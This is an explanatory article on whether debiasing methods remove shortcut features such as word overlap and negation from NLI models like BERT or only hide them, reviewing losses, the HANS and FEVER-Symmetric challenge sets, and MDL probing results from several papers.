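# Does debiasing remove shortcut features from language models or only hide them?

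## Shortcuts, debiasing methods and what "removed" can mean

In research on language understanding, debiasing means training or editing a model so that its predictions depend less on a shortcut feature, a surface property of the input that predicts the correct label in the training data without determining it. For example, a model that classifies pairs of sentences can score well by counting the words they share or detecting the word "not", then fail on pairs where these cues don't predict the label. "Bias" in this literature usually means this kind of regularity in a dataset, not social prejudice. Researchers have proposed many debiasing methods since 2019, and most raise accuracy on test sets where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. These gains don't show whether the shortcut feature is gone, whether it remains in the model without affecting the output, or whether the model now relies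 on a different shortcut.

### Natural language inference and its datasets

Most of the evidence comes from natural language inference (NLI). A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). In one example from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor", the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge", and the label is entailment.

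Two large collections supply the training data. SNLI, which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) presented in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, contains 570,152 pairs whose premises are mostly photo captions. Crowd workers saw a caption without its photo and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. MNLI (also called MultiNLI), which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) presented in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, repeats the procedure for 433,000 pairs with premises from ten genres of written and spoken English. Both are still in use. *Lost in Inference* (2024), for example, uses them as benchmarks for large language models. FEVER applies the same format to fact verification. A model reads a claim and a piece of evidence from Wikipedia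 and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is not enough to tell.

The workers who wrote the hypotheses had to produce many of them, and they fell into two habits that led to the shortcuts that matter most here. They added a *not* to make a sentence false and deleted words from the premise to make a true one, since both were quick. For the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", for example, one SNLI worker wrote the contradiction "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks".

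### Word overlap and negation

The overlap shortcut is to answer entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that the premise contains all the words of 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses in SNLI, against 0.2% of the neutral and contradictory ones. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs in the MNLI training set that support the rule and 261 that contradict it. The rule gives the right label for the example of the judge and the actor above, but it still answers entailment when the premise becomes "The actor was paid by the judge", which is wrong.

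Negation words in a hypothesis, such as *nobody*, *no*, *never* and *nothing*, are instead strong signs of contradiction. They are among several clues that help predict the label without the premise. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses alone, and it got 67.0% of SNLI and 53.9% of MNLI's matched test set right, where always giving the most common label would have scored about 35%. Counterexamples are rare in the training data. In the MNLI split used in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), 1,521 of 206,175 examples combine a negation word with the label entailment. FEVER has a similar problem. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) reports that 83% of the training occurrences of "did not" in claims go with the label "refutes", and that a model which never sees the evidence reaches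 61.7% accuracy, against 33.3% for a majority guess. These shortcuts can lead to obvious errors, such as a model taking "I love dogs" to contradict "I don't love cats", an example from *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019).

These habits don't lower a model's score on an ordinary test set, because the same workers wrote the test sentences. A challenge set is a test set in which following the shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy and colleagues built one, HANS, from sentence templates. In each HANS pair, the hypothesis uses only words from the premise, and half of the hypotheses follow from their premises. The set has 10,000 pairs for each of three versions of the overlap rule: any shared words, a contiguous stretch of the premise, or a complete grammatical constituent of it. BERT, the pretrained language model used in nearly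 all the debiasing work, did well on MNLI but answered "entailment" to almost everything in HANS. It was right on the entailed half, but its accuracy on the other half was mostly under 10%, where chance is 50%. It scored zero on pairs that merely swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

To build FEVER-Symmetric, Schuster and colleagues took each original claim and its evidence and wrote a second claim and second evidence that have the same relation but state a contrary fact. For "Tim Roth is an English actor", they wrote "Tim Roth is an American actor" and matching evidence. Combining each claim with each piece of evidence gives four pairs. Each claim then appears once with "supports" and once with "refutes", so no word in it helps predict the label. BERT scored 86.2% on FEVER's development pairs but 58.3% on the newly written ones.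 SNLI and MNLI also have "hard" subsets, which contain the test examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong.

### The recipe and four losses

The standard method uses two models. The first, a bias-only model, gets just enough information to exploit the shortcut, such as the hypothesis alone or a few numbers like the share of hypothesis words that occur in the premise. In *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020), it is instead a very small network, which is expected to learn little besides the shortcut, so the researcher doesn't have to name the shortcut in advance. The bias-only model's probabilities determine which training examples count for less in training the main model, usually BERT. After training, the researcher discards the bias-only model and tests the main model alone. The shortcut that the bias-only model captures is the targeted shortcut, and any other in the same data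 is untargeted. The baseline throughout is standard fine-tuning, which trains on the average loss without this correction.

Here $p_k$ is the probability the main model gives to label $k$, $b_k$ is the probability the bias-only model gives to it, and $y$ is the correct label. Standard fine-tuning minimises $-\log p_y$ over the training examples. Each debiasing method below changes that term.

*Example reweighting* multiplies the loss by the probability that the bias-only model leaves for the wrong labels:

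$$L = -(1-b_y)\,\log p_y$$

Reweighting gives little weight to training examples that the shortcut solves. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) uses it as a baseline for its own methods. *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* (Ravichander, Stacey and Rei, 2023) also divides each weight by the sum of the weights in its training batch, so that only their relative sizes matter. Reweighting needs some examples that the shortcut does not solve. In one artificial dataset that Clark and colleagues built, the bias-only model gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on nearly every example, so the weights were almost uniform and reweighting had little effect.

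*Product of experts* multiplies the two models' probabilities, rescales the result to sum to one, and trains the combination:

$$L = -\log \frac{p_y\, b_y}{\sum_k p_k\, b_k}$$

If the bias-only model already gets the answer right, the combined loss is small whatever the main model does, so the main model has little to gain from learning the shortcut too. Clark and colleagues also give a probabilistic argument. Split the input $x$ into the shortcut features $x^b$ and everything else, $x^{-b}$, and suppose that the two are independent once the label $c$ is known. Bayes' rule then gives

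$$p(c \mid x) \;\propto\; p(c \mid x^{-b})\,\frac{p(c \mid x^{b})}{p(c)}$$

The bias-only model supplies $p(c \mid x^b)$. With balanced classes, $p(c)$ is a constant and drops out. The main model then has to learn only $p(c \mid x^{-b})$, the prediction from everything except the shortcut. This argument depends on the independence assumption, which Clark and colleagues themselves think will often be too strong.

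*Debiased focal loss*, from Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, is reweighting with a dial on it:

$$L = -(1-b_y)^{\gamma}\,\log p_y$$

The method is standard fine-tuning when $\gamma = 0$ and plain reweighting when $\gamma = 1$. Larger values down-weight the easy examples more steeply. Mahabadi and colleagues set $\gamma = 2$.

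*Confidence regularization* keeps every example at full weight and changes the target instead. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, first train a teacher, a copy of the main model with standard fine-tuning, and take its probabilities $t_k$. They flatten these in proportion to how well the bias-only model does, and train the main model to match the flattened version:

$$L = -\sum_k s_k \log p_k, \qquad s_k = \frac{t_k^{\,1-b_y}}{\sum_j t_j^{\,1-b_y}}$$

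When $b_y$ is near 1, the target approaches an even split between the labels, and when it is near 0, the target approaches the teacher's original prediction. The main model still learns from the easy examples, but less confidently. Utama and colleagues designed the method this way because earlier methods reduced accuracy on ordinary test data.

Suppose the bias-only model gives a pair with full word overlap 0.9 for entailment and 0.05 for each of the other labels. If the correct label is entailment, $b_y$ is 0.9 and reweighting gives the pair a weight of 0.1. If the correct label is neutral, $b_y$ is 0.05 and the weight is 0.95. The table compares all four methods by how hard a training step pushes up the score of the correct label, as a multiple of the push under standard fine-tuning. The values are for a main model that starts out giving each label one third and a teacher that gives 0.98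 to the correct label.

| Method | Label is entailment | Label is neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Example reweighting | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Product of experts | 0.15 | 1.43 |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Confidence regularization | 0.16 | 0.96 |

The ratio in favour of the counterexample is about ninety to one for focal loss and between six and ten to one for the other methods. The table doesn't show that confidence regularization takes its target from the teacher rather than the label. If the teacher relied on the overlap and predicted "entailment" for the neutral pair, the main model learns that mistake almost in full.

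### Encoded, extractable, used

All four losses act on the main model's output probabilities. To examine what happens inside the model, it helps to divide it into two parts, as Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) do in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*. An encoder turns the sentence pair into a vector, called the representation, and a final classifier turns that vector into a label. In BERT, the representation is usually the vector at a special marker at the start of the input. Mendelson and Belinkov also define the shortcut features, with overlap equal to 1 if every hypothesis word occurs in the premise, in any order, and 0 otherwise, and negation equal to 1 if the hypothesis contains at least one word from a list of 27. "The bias was removed" can then mean at least three things.

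"Removed" can mean that the representation no longer *encodes* the feature, so nothing computed from the vector predicts the feature better than guessing without the vector. This is the strongest reading. If it holds, the final classifier cannot use the feature, because the vector is its only input. But no model that is good at the task can literally meet this standard. By McCoy and colleagues' count, about 89% of the fully overlapping pairs in MNLI are entailments, compared with about a third of all pairs in the dataset. A vector that distinguishes entailment from the other labels therefore carries some information about overlap, even if the model never compares two words. A sensible version of the claim has to allow for the information that the label itself gives about the feature.

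Removing the feature may also be undesirable. Clark and colleagues call the features they address essential to the task. A reader who missed the word *not* in a hypothesis would do badly at NLI.

A weaker claim is that the feature has become less *extractable*, meaning that it may still be present but is harder for a simple classifier to detect. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the feature from the frozen representation. Extractability is a matter of degree and depends on the kind of probe, since a larger network may detect a feature that a linear probe misses.

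"Removed" can also mean that the model no longer *uses* the feature, so its prediction stays the same when the overlap between the sentences changes but their meaning relation doesn't. Ravichander and colleagues measure this on artificial two-label data where the shortcut and the task are independent by construction. When the shortcut is present, a model that ignores it should predict each label about half the time, and a rate well away from 0.5 in either direction counts as bias.

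The words "in either direction" matter because a debiased model can stop following a shortcut while its output still depends on it in reverse. In another of their artificial datasets, Clark and colleagues put a token that usually gave away the label in front of each hypothesis, and a second token at the end to mark the cases where the first was random. This breaks the independence assumption behind product of experts. On the marked cases, the debiased model gave the label named by the first token an average probability of 22.5%, whereas a model that ignored the token would have given it 33%. The debiased model had learned to offset what the bias-only model would add.

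An invented example with four pairs shows how much encoding a feature can differ from using it. Suppose the representation has only two numbers, $m$ for whether the hypothesis follows from the premise and $o$ for full word overlap.

| Premise | Hypothesis | $m$ | $o$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse and the pilot left. | The pilot left. | 1 | 1 |
| The nurse thanked the pilot. | The pilot thanked the nurse. | 0 | 1 |
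| The pilot slept. | Someone was asleep. | 1 | 0 |
| The pilot slept. | The nurse ran home. | 0 | 0 |

A final classifier could answer "entailment" when $m$ is 1 and give $o$ a weight of zero. It would be right on all four pairs, and changing $o$ would never change its answer. A probe trained to find overlap would still succeed every time, because it needs only the second number. A classifier that used only $o$ would get the thanking and sleeping pairs wrong, which is the behaviour McCoy and colleagues found in BERT. The probe's result would be the same with either classifier, because the representation is the same. Probing alone therefore could not distinguish the two models, but a challenge set could.

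Extractability can also change separately. If we keep $m$ but replace $o$ with a number that is 1 when $m$ and $o$ differ and 0 when they agree, no information is lost, because the two numbers together still determine the overlap. But a linear probe can now get at most three of the four pairs right, and a researcher who trusted it might report that debiasing had weakened the feature.

None of this covers what the model relies on instead. A model that has stopped using overlap may use the meaning of the sentences, but it could also use another shortcut. Of the 261 MNLI pairs that go against the overlap rule, 133 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A loss that puts weight on those pairs rewards a model that adds a rule about negation as much as one that understands them. Gururangan and colleagues saw the same danger in cleaning the data,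 since deleting every contradiction that contains *no* would make *no* a sign of the other two labels. Utama and colleagues warned that models trained to avoid one bias might "become biased in some other ways".

### The assumption under test

Papers that propose debiasing methods mostly use challenge sets as evidence. Utama and colleagues report that confidence regularization raised BERT's score on HANS from 61.1% to 69.1% with no loss on MNLI. Mahabadi and colleagues used product of experts to raise the score on FEVER-Symmetric from 56.5% to 66.3%, and they describe the resulting kind of model as one that "does not rely on the shortcuts", which is a claim about use. *Learning from others' mistakes* calls its method "effective at removing potential biases present in training set", based on a rise from 55.1% to 60.0% on the same test. "Removing" could be read as any of the three claims, and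 the higher score isn't direct evidence for any of them.

Such gains show that predictions changed on the pairs where the shortcut misleads, but not why they changed. A model would also do better on the non-entailed half of HANS if it used the overlap feature to predict "entailment" less often when all the words match. Its scores on the entailed half would then drop, which is a good reason not to rely on a single average over both halves.

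Inferring a model's features from its scores therefore rests on an assumption. Mendelson and Belinkov explicitly state the assumption that better accuracy on challenge sets means the model has learned more robust features. Ravichander and colleagues describe it as an intuition about training, that a model forced off a known shortcut will turn to features relevant to the task. Both groups tested the idea and found evidence against it. Mendelson and Belinkov used probes and still found the shortcut feature in debiased models, while Ravichander and colleagues found that their models could switch to a shortcut that nobody had targeted.

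## Probing debiased models for the shortcut

Mendelson and Belinkov probed debiased models for the shortcut and usually found it more easily than in a model with standard fine-tuning, which suggests that debiasing makes a shortcut easier to extract. This difference is one of degree, and it depends on how the probe is scored.

### Why accuracy alone misleads

A probe's accuracy depends on more than the representation, because the probe is itself a trained model and can learn a task that the representation does little to help with. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn this way. In part-of-speech tagging, a probe reads a word's vector and chooses one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can learn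 these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

The vectors came from ELMo, a pretrained language model that preceded BERT. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% of the real tags right and 92.8% of the random ones. A linear probe did almost as well on the real tags, at 97.2%, but got only 71.2% of the random ones right. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, which is 4.5 points for the first probe and 26.0 for the second. The scores on the real tags alone don't show how much better the first probe is at memorising random tags.

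Control tasks also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that *love* is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, while the control task gives it the same tag everywhere. The best model for such a task is a pure memoriser, so the task may be a poor stand-in for one about language. A control also has to preserve any unintended cue the probe might exploit. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which probes LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, a probe might have detected only a vector's position in the chain of reasoning, so one control shuffles the real labels among vectors from the same position. An overlap probe might detect only the entailment label, which correlates with overlap in the training data.

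Accuracy also doesn't measure how easily a probe can extract the feature. Probes trained on two different representations can both reach 95% accuracy, even if one needs a hundred training examples and the other needs ten thousand.

### Counting the bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) evaluates a probe by the length of a message instead of by accuracy. Alice and Bob both have the representations $x_1, \dots, x_n$, but only Alice has the labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. This is 1 bit when $p$ is 0.5, about 0.15 bits when it is 0.9 and 3.3 bits when it is 0.1. The message is therefore short when the probe predicts the labels well, and confident mistakes add the most bits.

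Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, however, and sending him its weights would also cost bits. Online coding gets around this by having him train the same probe himself:

1. Alice and Bob agree on the type of probe, its random seed and its training procedure, and divide the data into blocks.
2. Alice sends the labels of the first block without a probe. With $K$ possible labels, each costs $\log_2 K$ bits.
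3. Both train a probe on all the labels sent so far. They use the same data and the same seed, so they get the same probe.
4. Alice uses that probe to encode the next block, and Bob uses his copy to decode it. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until Bob has every label.

If the blocks end at positions $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, and $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels, the whole message has length

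$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

Compression compares this with the cost of sending every label without a probe:

$$C = \frac{n \log_2 K}{L_{\text{online}}}$$

Sending 1,000 binary labels, half of each kind, takes 1,000 bits without a probe. If a probe reduces this to 400 bits, the compression is 2.5. The invented figures below compare such a case with a second representation from which the probe learns more slowly.

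| Labels sent | First representation: bits per label | Total bits | Second representation: bits per label | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 1.00 | 20 | 1.00 | 20 |
| 21–100 | 0.75 | 60 | 1.00 | 80 |
| 101–500 | 0.45 | 180 | 0.80 | 320 |
| 501–1,000 | 0.28 | 140 | 0.28 | 140 |
| All | | 400 | | 560 |

The two probes do equally well on the last 500 labels, so a test at the end of training would show no difference between the representations. But compression is 2.5 for the first probe and 1.8 for the second, because the second needed several hundred labels to learn what the first had mostly learned after a hundred.

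Voita and Titov applied the measure to Hewitt and Liang's control task. On ELMo's lowest layer, accuracy gives the wrong ranking, since the probe scored 96.3% on the random tags and 93.7% on the real ones. But the random tags took 302 kilobits to send, compared with 173 for the real ones. A second way of computing the length, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, gave similar results. Researchers still use this kind of probe on language models, as in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

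The saving can't, on average, exceed the information that the representation holds about the labels, so high compression shows that the feature is there. Low compression is much weaker evidence that the feature is absent, since a different probe might have compressed the labels further. Compression also depends on the size of the dataset, because a larger dataset leaves more labels to send once the probe is well trained. It is therefore safe to compare two models on the same probing data, but not to compare an overlap score with a negation score.

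### Three probes and a range of debiased models

Mendelson and Belinkov built probes for three features. Overlap and NegWords are the overlap and negation features defined earlier. Subsequence is a stricter form of overlap in which the whole hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise. They left out the version of overlap based on grammatical constituents because MNLI has too few examples of it.

Pairs with the feature are a minority in all their datasets. They collected all of these pairs and drew an equal number at random from the rest, so guessing gives 50% accuracy and each label has exactly one bit of entropy. The resulting training sets vary a lot in size, with 126,232 pairs for NegWords on MNLI, 18,542 for Overlap and 5,432 for Subsequence. The test sets are small, with only 154 pairs for Subsequence on MNLI, so one point of accuracy there is one or two pairs. Online coding is less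 affected because it uses the training set.

The main model was always BERT-base, and the probe was always linear. For comparison, they probed BERT with random weights, BERT as pretrained, and BERT after standard fine-tuning. The debiased models used debiased focal loss, product of experts or confidence regularization, with one of three kinds of bias-only model. The first kind received only the shortcut as input, either word-overlap features or the hypothesis alone. The second was a full-size BERT trained on a small sample, 2,000 examples for MNLI. The third was TinyBERT, which has 4.4 million parameters, compared with BERT-base's 110 million. They trained some bias-only models first and then kept them fixed, and trained others jointly with the main model. Some combinations failed to converge, which left six to eight debiased models for each probe. They trained each model with five random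 seeds.

The table gives their averages for MNLI. The HANS columns show accuracy on the non-entailed pairs of the matching HANS subset.

| Model | Bias-only model | Overlap: compression | Overlap: probe accuracy | Overlap: HANS | Subsequence: compression | Subsequence: HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | none | 1.4 | 59.7% | – | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained | none | 1.9 | 77.4% | – | 1.9 | – |
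| Standard fine-tuning | none | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Focal loss, joint | overlap features | 4.0 | 92.6% | 67.4% | 4.4 | 28.4% |
| Product of experts, joint | overlap features | 4.0 | 91.7% | 65.3% | 4.2 | 17.4% |
| Confidence regularization | BERT on a sample | 4.6 | 92.3% | 53.2% | 4.3 | 18.4% |
| Focal loss | BERT on a sample | 4.1 | 92.2% | 57.1% | 3.9 | 38.4% |
| Focal loss | TinyBERT | 4.8 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 4.6 | 45.9% |
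| Focal loss, joint | TinyBERT | 4.9 | 93.0% | 74.0% | 4.7 | 57.6% |
| Product of experts | TinyBERT | 3.6 | 90.9% | 63.5% | 3.9 | 13.2% |
| Product of experts, joint | TinyBERT | 4.2 | 92.0% | 73.1% | 4.3 | 27.2% |

All eight debiased models do better on HANS than the baseline, and the shortcut is easier to extract from each of them. Overlap compression, which measures this extractability, rises from 1.9 in pretrained BERT to 3.2 after standard fine-tuning on MNLI and as much as 4.9 after debiasing. Accuracy on the misleading pairs rises from 38.9% in the baseline to about 75% after debiasing. The baseline's HANS accuracy is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 18.8 points over the five seeds, but its compression varies by only 0.2.

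TinyBERT produced the highest compression, even though no shortcut was specified for it. It produced more than the bias-only model that uses word overlap directly.

### Negation, and the exceptions on SNLI

Compression for negation also rose after debiasing, but the size of the increase varied by dataset. On SNLI, it rose from 3.48 after standard fine-tuning to between 4.41 and 5.24 after debiasing. On MNLI, it rose from 2.42 to between 2.60 and 2.85. On FEVER, it rose only slightly, from 2.97 to between 3.00 and 3.31, and several of those gains are smaller than the spread between random seeds.

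Some of these models became no better at the task. Confidence regularization had the highest negation compression on MNLI, at 2.85, but its accuracy on the hard subset was 76.6%, compared with 76.7% for the baseline. On FEVER-Symmetric, it scored 56.2% and the baseline scored 56.0%. Mendelson and Belinkov conclude that the accessibility of a shortcut does not always correspond to the model's predictions. The MNLI comparison is loose, though, because negation is only one of the clues that determine which pairs are in the hard subset.

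The exceptions come from SNLI's word-overlap probes. The baseline had a compression of 4.6 for Overlap and 5.4 for Subsequence. Confidence regularization lowered these to 4.2 and 4.4, and focal loss with a fixed TinyBERT lowered them to 4.1 and 4.5. Both methods still did better than the baseline on HANS. Confidence regularization, for example, raised accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs from 48.4% to 62.0%. On MNLI, the same focal loss with the same TinyBERT gave nearly the highest compression of all, so the effect depends on the data as well as the loss.

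Across the three datasets and three features, Mendelson and Belinkov's tables allow 50 comparisons between a debiased model and its baseline. Compression is higher for the debiased model in 46 of them, and the other four are these SNLI results. The comparisons are not independent, because the overlap and subsequence probes read the same models and all the models for a dataset share one baseline. Still, higher compression after debiasing is the most consistent pattern in the paper.

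### What else could explain the rise

The probe may be using the entailment label to predict overlap. If entailments make up about 89% of the fully overlapping pairs, as in McCoy and colleagues' count, and about a third of the others, then predicting overlap for every entailment would be right about 78% of the time. That would account for much of the probe's accuracy but not all of it, since the probe reaches 88.8% on the baseline and 93% on the best debiased models. Mendelson and Belinkov also tried probing sets with examples from a single NLI label, where the label can't help predict overlap, and saw the same trends.

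Debiased models might instead retain more information of every kind. To test this, Mendelson and Belinkov ran the MNLI models on nine of the ten tasks in SentEval, a collection of probing tasks for linguistic properties such as verb tense, sentence length and whether the subject is singular or plural. Fine-tuning mostly lowered compression on these tasks compared with pretrained BERT, whereas it had raised compression for the shortcuts. On average, the debiased models had slightly higher compression than the fine-tuned baseline. For example, compression rose from 2.38 to 2.52 for tense and from 1.83 to 1.96 for subject number. It rose more for sentence length, from 1.49 to 2.24, but the baseline figure has a standard deviation of 1.2.

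Except for sentence length, these increases are between 1% and 7%. Averaged across the debiased MNLI models, the increase is about 34% for Overlap and Subsequence and about 12% for NegWords. The control is therefore good evidence that debiasing affects word overlap specifically. The evidence is weaker for negation on MNLI, because 12% is not far above the 7% increase for subject number.

Mendelson and Belinkov also varied the strength of debiasing within a single method, training models with focal loss and setting its focusing parameter $\gamma$ to 1, 2, 3 and 4. At $\gamma = 4$, a pair that the bias-only model gets right with a probability of 0.9 keeps only 0.0001 of its loss, so the main model learns almost nothing from it. Yet compression for Overlap and Subsequence on MNLI rose with $\gamma$. This is better evidence of a causal effect than a comparison of different methods, which also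 differ in other ways. Compression probably rises because a model has to recognise overlapping pairs before it can treat them differently.

Mendelson and Belinkov sometimes say that debiased models *encode* more of the shortcut, but their probes support only the narrower claim that it is more extractable. Pretrained BERT may already hold most of the information about overlap in a form that a linear probe misses, and training may only make it easier for such a probe to extract. Probes of several sizes on the same models could help distinguish this from a real increase in information. Neither greater extractability nor an increase in information would show that the model's predictions depend on the feature.

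### Does more robust mean more extractable?

Mendelson and Belinkov make a stronger claim in their abstract, that the harder training pushes a model towards unbiased predictions, the more of the shortcut its representation contains. Apart from the sweep of $\gamma$, they support this with seven correlations across debiased models between the gain on a challenge set and the compression of the probe, and they report no significance tests.

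A correlation $r$ over $n$ models can be tested with

$$t = \frac{r\sqrt{n-2}}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

which has $n-2$ degrees of freedom. The last column of the table uses this formula to give the correlation that each row would need to pass a two-sided test at the 5% level.

| Probe | Dataset | Models | Reported correlation | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegWords | SNLI | 6 | 0.757 | 0.811 |
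| NegWords | MNLI | 7 | −0.257 | 0.754 |
| NegWords | FEVER | 7 | 0.289 | 0.754 |
| Overlap | SNLI | 7 | 0.752 | 0.754 |
| Overlap | MNLI | 8 | 0.358 | 0.707 |
| Subsequence | SNLI | 7 | 0.672 | 0.754 |
| Subsequence | MNLI | 8 | 0.626 | 0.707 |

None of the seven passes, though Overlap on SNLI comes very close. Four would pass a one-sided test, which checks only for a positive correlation, but two of those would barely pass. A one-sided test is appropriate when there was a reason to expect the direction in advance, however, and Mendelson and Belinkov call their finding surprising.

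A relationship may still exist, because with seven models the test would usually miss a true correlation of 0.6. But the data can't support the claim that the more robust of two debiased models also has the more extractable shortcut. Confidence regularization doesn't fit that ranking, since on MNLI it had the third-highest overlap compression of the eight debiased models but the smallest gain on the matching HANS pairs.

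### A likely mix-up of units

In the row for random weights, the compression of 1.4 on MNLI overlap is oddly high for a probe that is right 59.7% of the time. On balanced binary labels, a probe that has learned nothing should have a compression of about 1.0. One that is right 60% of the time, and always gives its answer a probability of 0.6, needs 0.97 bits per label, for a compression of 1.03. Even a probe that gave the correct label a probability of 1 on a fifth of the pairs and 0.5 on the rest, which yields the same accuracy, would need 0.8 bits per label and reach a compression of 1.25.

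Random-weight models have compressions between 1.37 and 1.48 on all the shortcut probes. These numbers are close to 1.44, the number of bits in a nat ($1/\ln 2$). Deep-learning software normally reports losses in nats, which use natural logarithms instead of logarithms to base 2. A guess between two labels has a code length of 1 bit, or 0.69 nats. If the uniform code is in bits and the probe's code is in nats, a probe that only guesses appears to have a compression of 1.44.

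The published tables aren't enough to prove that this happened, but it would explain more than one row. For NegWords on MNLI, pretrained BERT has a compression of 1.57 but a probe accuracy of only 52.8%, barely above chance. Dividing 1.57 by 1.44 gives 1.09, which is far more plausible at that accuracy.

If the explanation is right, the overlap figures for MNLI should be about 1.3 for pretrained BERT, 2.2 after standard fine-tuning and 3.4 for the debiased model with the most extractable shortcut, instead of 1.9, 3.2 and 4.9. The debiased model would still compress the labels about 1.5 times as well as the baseline, and the correlations would be exactly the same, so the comparison between models would still hold. The error would matter to someone who interpreted the raw numbers on their own or compared them with Voita and Titov's.

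### Two repeat measurements

Two later papers that propose new training methods also probed existing ones. Both report HANS scores as averages over entailed and non-entailed pairs.

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, compared standard fine-tuning with example reweighting, product of experts and confidence regularization, all with the same TinyBERT as the bias-only model. On MNLI they got these averages:

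| Method | Overlap | Subsequence | NegWords | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 3.29 | 3.21 | 2.44 | 61.2% |
| Example reweighting | 3.68 | 3.66 | 2.53 | 66.2% |
| Product of experts | 3.68 | 3.82 | 2.47 | 67.3% |
| Confidence regularization | 4.34 | 4.03 | 2.70 | 64.9% |

All three debiasing methods raised compression in all 21 comparisons, which cover three features on MNLI, the same three on SNLI, and negation on FEVER. Some of the differences are tiny. For example, product of experts raised compression for negation on MNLI from 2.44 to 2.47, with standard deviations of about 0.1.

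These measurements help with two doubts about the original ones. On MNLI and SNLI, Mendelson and Belinkov trained confidence regularization for five epochs (passes through the data) but the other two losses for three. That difference could matter, because Lyu and colleagues found that the probe's accuracy on ordinary BERT changes from one epoch to the next. Lyu and colleagues trained every model for five epochs and still found the rise. The second doubt concerns SNLI, where Mendelson and Belinkov saw overlap compression fall under confidence regularization. Lyu and colleagues saw it rise from 4.39 to 5.20 with the same loss. Mendelson and Belinkov had used a different bias-only model, a BERT trained on 3,000 examples, which may explain the fall, although the training set-ups differ in other ways too.

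This replication is only partly independent. Lyu and colleagues refer to Mendelson and Belinkov's code for the probes, and their baseline figures for MNLI nearly match Mendelson and Belinkov's. If the code mixes bits and nats, Lyu and colleagues' numbers probably have the same error.

Their results also count against the idea that robustness and extractability increase together. Of the three debiasing methods, confidence regularization has the highest compression for every feature on MNLI but improves least on HANS. It also has the highest compression on FEVER and improves least on FEVER-Symmetric.

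Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) tested a wider range of debiasing methods in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*. Besides product of experts and confidence regularization, they tested GroupDRO, which trains for the worst-performing group of examples, and JTT, which trains a second time with more weight on the first model's mistakes. They also tested DFR, which retrains only the final classifier; Minimax, which learns the weights of the training examples during training; "weak learner", the method from *Learning from others' mistakes*; CNC, which contrasts the representations of examples; and RNF, which averages them.

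| Method | Overlap | Subsequence | Negation | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 62.4% |
| GroupDRO | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 72.5% |
| Product of experts | 3.9 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 69.7% |
| Confidence regularization | 4.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 71.9% |
| JTT | 3.9 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 71.8% |
| DFR | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 72.3% |
| Minimax | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 72.4% |
| Weak learner | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 71.8% |
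| CNC | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 72.4% |
| RNF | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 69.9% |

One of these rows is probably a copying error. Product of experts and JTT have identical compression for all three features and identical probe accuracies in the appendix. All the standard deviations match too, even though these are different training methods whose HANS scores differ by two points. At most one of the rows is reliable, and the paper doesn't show which.

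The other rows confirm the main result for confidence regularization, which raises overlap compression from 2.9 to 4.5. Minimax, the weak learner and RNF show smaller increases. But compression doesn't rise with every method. DFR leaves the encoder unchanged, so its differences from standard fine-tuning, at most 0.1, show roughly how much the measurement varies by chance. GroupDRO's differences are between 0.2 and 0.4, with standard deviations of the same size, and CNC's go in both directions. These three methods still have some of the highest HANS scores in the table.

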